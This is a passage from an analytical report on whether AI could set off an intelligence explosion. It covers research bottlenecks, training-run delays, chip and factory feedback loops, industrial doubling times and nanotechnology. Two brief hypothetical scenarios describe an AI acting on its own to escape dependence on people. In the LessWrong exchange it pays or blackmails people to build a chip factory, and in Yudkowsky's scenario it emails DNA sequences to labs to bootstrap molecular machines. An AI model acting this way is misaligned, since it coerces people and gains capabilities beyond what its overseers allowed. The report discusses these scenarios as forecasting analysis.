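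The most direct test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but expect it to be expensive, so they suggest using AI agents for the extra labour. Companies could spend even less by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

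Doubling the number of researchers reveals very little about the elasticity. With equal weights, progress would be 1.33 times faster at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41 times at 1 and 1.47 times at 2.58, and no manager could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be about 2, 10 and 35 times faster, respectively. Only AI can supply that much extra labour, so an experiment with agents would be more informative as well as cheaper.

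Something like this may already be happening. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If other research inputs had stayed the same, researchers could learn a lot about the elasticity from the resulting change in the rate of software progress. Outsiders can't estimate it this way because they don't know how much work the agents did at the start or how much compute went to experiments.

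Companies could publish that information, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports on how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers. A record over several years would also replace Whitfill and Wu's constant ratio with data. To show whether experiments must grow, companies could report how often an improvement found at small scale still works in a frontier model, and whether the smallest reliable experiment is getting bigger.

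Theory is unlikely to settle the question before then. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI replacing human researchers, acknowledges that experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves a full account of compute to future work.

### The wait for training runs

Even a developer with plenty of compute for experiments has to wait about three months for a frontier model to train. Chan and colleagues treat this wait as a separate obstacle from the supply of compute, and say there is no direct evidence on how much it would slow an explosion.

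Davidson's definition of an explosion requires effective training compute to grow 100,000-fold within a year. If every run takes three months, the company can train only four models in that year, and each would need about 18 times as much effective compute as the last. At the recent rate of tenfold a year, each would have about 1.8 times as much.

But a training run doesn't have to last three months. Forethought points out that better algorithms could progressively speed up both training and experiments. If training became a hundred times more efficient, a company could still train for three months and get a much better model. It could also train a model as good as the last one in about a day, or train for nine days with ten times the effective compute of the last run. Shorter runs would let each model start helping with the next one sooner, but each improvement would be smaller.

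Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run by giving it more practice at particular tasks or better tools. Chan and colleagues mention this as a way to avoid the wait, but say it is unclear how much improvement it can bring.

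## Could AI speed up or replace the factories?

If software improvements stall on existing chips, AI developers will need new hardware to make much more progress. AI might then improve chip technology, help build more factories, or find a way to make chips without them.

### Is it enough to design the factory?

In an old exchange on the forum LessWrong, a sceptic of fast takeoff pointed out that engineers design processors so that no sequence of instructions can permanently change the circuits. A program can therefore get better hardware only by acting on the outside world, usually through people, who are slow. Another participant suggested that a program might learn to alter its own processor by manipulating the currents inside it, but offered no evidence that this could work.

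A third participant described how an AI could stop depending on people to make its chips. The AI designs a machine with an automated chip factory attached and gets people to build it, perhaps by paying or blackmailing them. From then on, the machine can make its own improved chips. If software on today's hardware can't design such a factory, people will still be needed to build new hardware until a later generation can run software that can, and then once more to build the factory itself.

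The sceptic accepted that existing hardware might be good enough for the design, but thought a fast takeoff required much more. The factory would have to make a lot besides chips, and the robots needed to run it were far beyond anything available. The AI would also lack many relevant facts and make serious mistakes. If each improvement took years, the rest of the world would be improving too, so the sceptic wouldn't call it a fast takeoff.

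The reply was that an AI could improve its software first and leave the hardware until it was smart enough to deal with factories easily. The sceptic asked how anyone knew that software improvements could make it that smart, and nobody had a good answer.

The sceptic was right that a design isn't enough, but people might have to build only the first automated factory, or the first few. After that, the pace would depend on how quickly those factories could build more.

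### Better chips from existing fabs

AI could improve chips without adding factories, through the chip technology loop. Forethought expects AI to automate chip technology research later than AI research. Specialists outside AI companies hold much of the knowledge and pass it on to apprentices, so there is less data to train on. The tasks are also more varied, and researchers have to test many ideas with physical experiments.

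Once AI does the research, progress could well accelerate. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. This is like an *r* of 5, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. But those inputs include laboratories and equipment, which an AI that only thinks would not increase. The simplest correction, which Ho and Whitfill used for software experiments, is to multiply *r* by the share of spending that goes on thinking, so the result stays above 1 if that share is more than a fifth. But if thinking is a poor substitute for physical experiments, progress would hit a ceiling, just as it might when AI researchers run short of compute.

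Forethought puts the chance that this loop could keep accelerating by itself at about 65%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to its estimate that each turn of the loop would take months. He thought improvements to ASML's machines would take longer because they often require new fabs, and Forethought agreed. The concession matters because the largest gains probably depend on new manufacturing processes.

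AI could also increase the output of existing fabs. Leading fabs already run day and night, so most of the gain would have to come from faster processing or fewer faulty chips. If 70% of the chips on a wafer work, perfect manufacturing would increase the number of working chips by 43%, but a fab could make this gain only once.

### How much room is left?

Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm and about a millionfold in total. The millionfold figure comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. Computers that avoid erasing information might use less energy than this, but nobody has built a useful one on a large scale.

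The supply of energy sets the limit on chip production. Forethought estimates that production could grow by a factor of about 100,000 using energy captured on Earth, and by another factor of a billion using all the energy the Sun gives off. The table converts these factors into doublings.

| Loop | Delay in each turn | Chance that it could accelerate by itself | Room for growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
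| Chip technology, current paradigm | Months | 65% for the loop as a whole | 100 times | 7 |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | Months, or years with new machines | As above | 1 million times | 20 |
| Chip production on Earth | Years | 80% for the loop as a whole | 100,000 times | 17 |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | Years | As above | 10<sup>14</sup> times | 47 |

Greenblatt also questioned measuring chip technology by computation per joule, because a chip that is cheaper but uses as much energy as the old one would be progress that this measure doesn't capture. The authors agreed, and said they had chosen the measure to get a clean estimate of the limits. The choice makes little difference to the overall limit, because total computation is the energy supply multiplied by the computation per joule. It matters more in the near future, when a developer might have plenty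 of power but too few chips.

These limits are too far away to stop a hardware loop soon. At one doubling a year, as in the earlier example where manufacture takes a year, chip technology would reach the hundredfold limit in about seven years and Landauer's limit in about 20. Going past the hundredfold limit would mean replacing the kind of chip the industry knows how to make.

### How fast could industry copy itself?

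Building more fabs takes more than chip companies. Greenblatt expected a hardware-driven explosion to look more like AI labour expanding the whole economy, since at the very least the energy supply would have to grow. He still thought deliberate efforts to automate chip production would probably cause most of the acceleration, and the authors agreed.

At first, people would do most of the construction. Better planning could make them much faster, since Tesla's factory in Shanghai went up in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. But the number of workers would still limit how much they could build at once. Robots would remove this limit if they could build more robots, along with the factories and power plants that robots need.

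Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones in the same time. By itself, this produces steady exponential growth. Growth accelerates if the robots also get better, and slows if raw materials take more and more work to extract. Forethought notes that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcer materials, which is one reason it gives the chip production loop an 80% chance of accelerating.

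*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long one doubling would take. It uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. The analysis assumes that AI and robots do all the work but manufacturing technology otherwise stays the same.

The calculation is easiest to see with only one industry. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and *d* dollars of replacements for worn-out equipment, and that producing it takes *b* dollars of equipment and buildings. If the industry reinvests everything left over, it grows at a yearly rate of

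*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*b*

With made-up values of 0.50 for *a*, 0.05 for *d* and 0.60 for *b*, the growth rate *g* is 0.75 per year, so the doubling time is ln(2)/*g*, or about 11 months. With 398 industries, the calculation gives the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together.

The next table gives the resulting doubling times in years. Each row adds a complication to the ones above it.

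| Assumption | Machines used as much as now | Factories staffed day and night | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy take more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New equipment and buildings take time to become useful | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

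Robots add little to the doubling time because they would pay for themselves quickly. The analysis assumes a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 to make and does $30 worth of work an hour, almost nonstop. It would earn about $260,000 a year and cover its cost in about six weeks. Computers are cheaper still, if one server can provide the computing for more than a hundred workers. That number depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times more, the largest increase the analysis tests, the doubling time at current levels of use rises to 2.1 years.

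Slow construction would limit growth less than the full construction time suggests. Builders use materials gradually, so the average delay between using them and finishing the building is about half the construction time. TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than three years, so its average delay would be somewhat under two years. Even with a two-year delay for every building and a six-month delay for all equipment, the economy would double in about a year and a half, because projects started earlier would keep finishing in the meantime. This estimate assumes day-and-night staffing and includes the costs of robots and computers.

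Consumption makes a bigger difference, although competition might keep consumption down. If two countries start at the same size and could both grow at a rate of 0.8, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will be producing twice as much after two years.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also finds that physical output would double roughly every year. It uses the same kind of tables, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the method is sound.

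### How much would this speed up AI?

A doubling time of about a year is plausible only if robots can do all the work. The sceptic in the LessWrong exchange mainly doubted that they could, while the calculation assumes that they can. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that current robots may lack dexterity and intelligence, but argues that advanced AI could straightforwardly solve both problems. Better AI would help a robot decide what to do with its hands, but it's less clear how soon it would lead to hands that are cheap and durable enough for millions of factory jobs.

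Energy could also slow growth more than the table suggests. Quadrupling the economy's stock of equipment and buildings would largely exhaust the world's oil, and burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. In the analysis, the doubling time with day-and-night staffing is about 1.5 years if the economy runs entirely on solar power with batteries, and about 1.4 years if it runs on nuclear power. Both are longer than the table's one-year figure, which is supposed to cover the switch away from fossil fuels, and neither includes construction delays.

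The growth rate also applies to an economy that already makes things in the right proportions. Machinery is about 1% of American output now but would be 17% of the fastest-growing economy, and construction would rise from 5% to almost 20%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says this change would take several years. The tables average over everything an industry makes, so they can't show whether one hard-to-copy product, such as ASML's lithography machines, would delay everything else.

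Even if all this worked, it wouldn't necessarily make chip production grow faster than it does now. An economy that doubles every 1.2 years grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year, while the number of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3. AI companies have achieved that rate by taking a rising share of the world's wafers, memory and electricity, which can't continue for long once the share is large. An automated industry would let growth continue past that point.

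At 1.2 years per doubling, the 17 doublings available on Earth would take about 20 years. If better technology made each doubling 10% shorter than the last, they would take about ten years. Either pace would transform the world, but much more slowly than a takeoff in months. Both fit the slower camp's forecast of a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years.

The analysis is deliberately conservative about technology, so growth could be faster if AI invented much better ways to manufacture. It could also be slower. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against explosive growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but leaves open how much regulation and physical bottlenecks in production would matter. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Chan and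 colleagues say that even superhuman AI may not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

### Can two weak loops make a strong one?

So far, this report has assessed each loop on its own. But better software helps AI design chips, and better chips help AI improve software, so the loops can reinforce each other. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* makes this argument informally and relies on mathematical work that Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden had yet to publish. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues including Houlden, now provides a formal model.

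They treat the economy as a network of research sectors with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and in the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Diminishing returns work against both loops, since ideas get harder to find in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns.

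A much simpler example shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does all the research, and its research effort is the efficiency of its software multiplied by the power of its chips. Each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency *r*<sub>s</sub> times and chip performance *r*<sub>c</sub> times. Multiplying the two adds their doublings, so research effort doubles *r*<sub>s</sub> + *r*<sub>c</sub> times. Progress accelerates if

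*r*<sub>s</sub> + *r*<sub>c</sub> > 1

Suppose *r*<sub>s</sub> is 0.7 and *r*<sub>c</sub> is 0.5. If only software improved, each doubling of research effort would take about 35% longer than the last. If only chips improved, each would take twice as long as the last. If both improved, the two values would add up to 1.2, and each doubling would eventually take about 11% less time than the one before. This calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research and that making chips takes no time. If extra income also paid for more chips, that would add a third term to the sum.

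This makes an explosion much easier to reach. Ho and Whitfill's lowest estimate for software was an *r* of 0.96, which their correction for experiments would cut to about 0.32. Chip research would then have to contribute a little under 0.7, well below the historical figure of 5 for all inputs. So even if progress from software alone would slow down, software and chips together could still accelerate.

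Forethought estimates about a 75% chance that software and chip technology together could accelerate, and about a 90% chance that all three loops together could. If the software loop had a 50% chance and the chip technology loop an independent 65% chance, at least one would succeed about 82% of the time, even if neither helped the other. Forethought's 75% estimate makes sense only if it thinks the two would often fail for the same reasons.

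In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. They also find that tasks AI can't yet do needn't prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough. Good data on those tasks are still lacking.

The singularity comes from the mathematics, as it did for Solomonoff. Ord's theorem rules out a singularity if every turn of the loop takes some minimum time, and a factory would impose such a minimum. Growth could still become very fast, and in models like this most of the growth comes shortly before the end.

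Manufacturing delays could also make progress uneven in a combined software and hardware loop, because AI can use a software improvement almost at once but has to wait for better chips. If software progress can't accelerate on its own, each new generation of chips would set off a burst of software research that would fade until the next generation arrived. The loop could still accelerate over many years, but each burst would depend on the fabs.

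How much AI could speed up the factories also depends on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the usual practice of predicting an explosion from past growth rates. If much of the work has to happen in sequence, adding AI researchers helps less than those rates imply. This seems especially relevant to chip manufacturing, where engineers often need results from one batch of wafers before they know what to change in the next.

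In Forethought's fastest scenario, a software explosion of at least six orders of magnitude makes AI good enough to shorten the delays in chip technology and chip production before software progress slows. In its most gradual scenario, software and chip technology are not enough to accelerate AI progress, which starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as AI takes over manufacturing. The fastest scenario depends on how much a very intelligent AI could shorten the time it takes to build things.

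### Could nanotechnology replace the fabs?

Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence wouldn't have to wait for human industry. In a scenario he published in 2008, an AI works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs, then emails DNA sequences to commercial labs. Someone mixes the products the labs mail back, which assemble into a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions. The AI uses that machine to build a better one, and soon it can manufacture almost anything quickly.

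This is a form of molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building products by positioning individual molecules or atoms. Chan and colleagues mention "highly scalable atom-by-atom manufacturing", for which they cite the engineer Eric Drexler, among the technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring forward by years or decades.

Living things are the best evidence that manufacturing systems can copy themselves quickly. They build complicated structures from molecules, and some reproduce far faster than any factory could. Forethought points out that a population of fruit flies can double in days. Each fly has a brain, so the amount of biological computing doubles too. Forty doublings would turn one gram of flies into about a million tonnes. At one to three days per doubling, that would take six weeks to four months.

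A comment on *The industrial explosion*, a LessWrong post, suggests a way to use this speed. Small, fast-breeding creatures would multiply, then merge and metamorphose into large biological robots. These would build ordinary mines and factories, which would make chips and power equipment. The commenter says this would also have the advantage of avoiding complicated global supply chains.

But flies double quickly only when they have plenty of food, which other organisms have to grow. A million tonnes of flies would need several million tonnes of food. Algae need only light, water and minerals, and some also double within a day. But they soon run out of sunlit space. Energy and materials would therefore limit biological factories too, though probably at a much larger scale than today's industry.

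Forethought raises a different problem. A fly's brain can't run other programs, and general-purpose computing hardware might take longer to grow. But flies didn't evolve to produce computing power as fast as possible, so a machine designed to do that could do better. Forethought cautiously concludes that effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about a hundred times faster than its recent growth. Forethought bases this on what physics might allow and doesn't estimate how long it would take to reach that rate.

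*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* is more sceptical and judges a fast takeoff to be "possible but unlikely", mostly because efficiency has limits. Engineers constantly face trade-offs. A heavier car, for example, is safer but uses more fuel. If today's chips and living cells are already close to the best possible compromises, a superintelligence would have less room to improve on them. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders bring the argument back to software, replying that a fast takeoff doesn't need nanotechnology because there is plenty of room to improve intelligence itself.

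### Could an AI design it without experiments?

The other main objection is that nobody can design a molecular machine by thought alone. Molecules behave in complicated ways, and a design that seems sound may fall apart or do something else when built. One participant in the LessWrong discussions contrasted this with game-playing AIs such as AlphaZero, which could play against itself millions of times, with a clear winner each time and no harm from mistakes. In most fields, a failed experiment takes time and money. The same participant also thought Drexler understates the doubt about whether the technology is possible at all.

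An AI could replace some experiments with simulations. But accurate simulations of molecules take a great deal of compute, and another participant argued that the AI would therefore need more compute to design advanced nanotechnology and would have to expand ordinary industry to get it. In the meantime, it would have to manage with hired people and clumsy robots.

The most interesting reply was that the first nanotechnology wouldn't have to work well. It could be useful even if it needed extreme cold, a vacuum and very pure ingredients, and wasted most of its energy. If it could copy itself until it filled a beaker and make a wide range of designs within a day, it could run perhaps a billion different experiments at once. The AI would then hardly need simulations. On this view, a shortage of compute would matter only if even a crude first version were very hard to design.

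This is a good answer to the claim that nanotechnology needs far more compute from the start. Like a slightly better chip, a crude molecular machine only has to be good enough to help with the next one. Biologists already test billions of protein variants together, which makes the billion experiments less far-fetched. But they can do this only when a simple test picks out the variants that work, such as checking whether they stick to a target. An AI would find it much harder to learn why a billion tiny machines had failed.

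The reply also depends on a crude version that nobody has built yet. Until it exists, the AI has to experiment in ordinary laboratories. If each attempt takes a month and the first working machine takes fifty attempts in a row, building it will take about four years, even if the AI designs every attempt instantly. The AI could shorten this by running attempts in parallel, but only when it doesn't need the result of one to choose the next.
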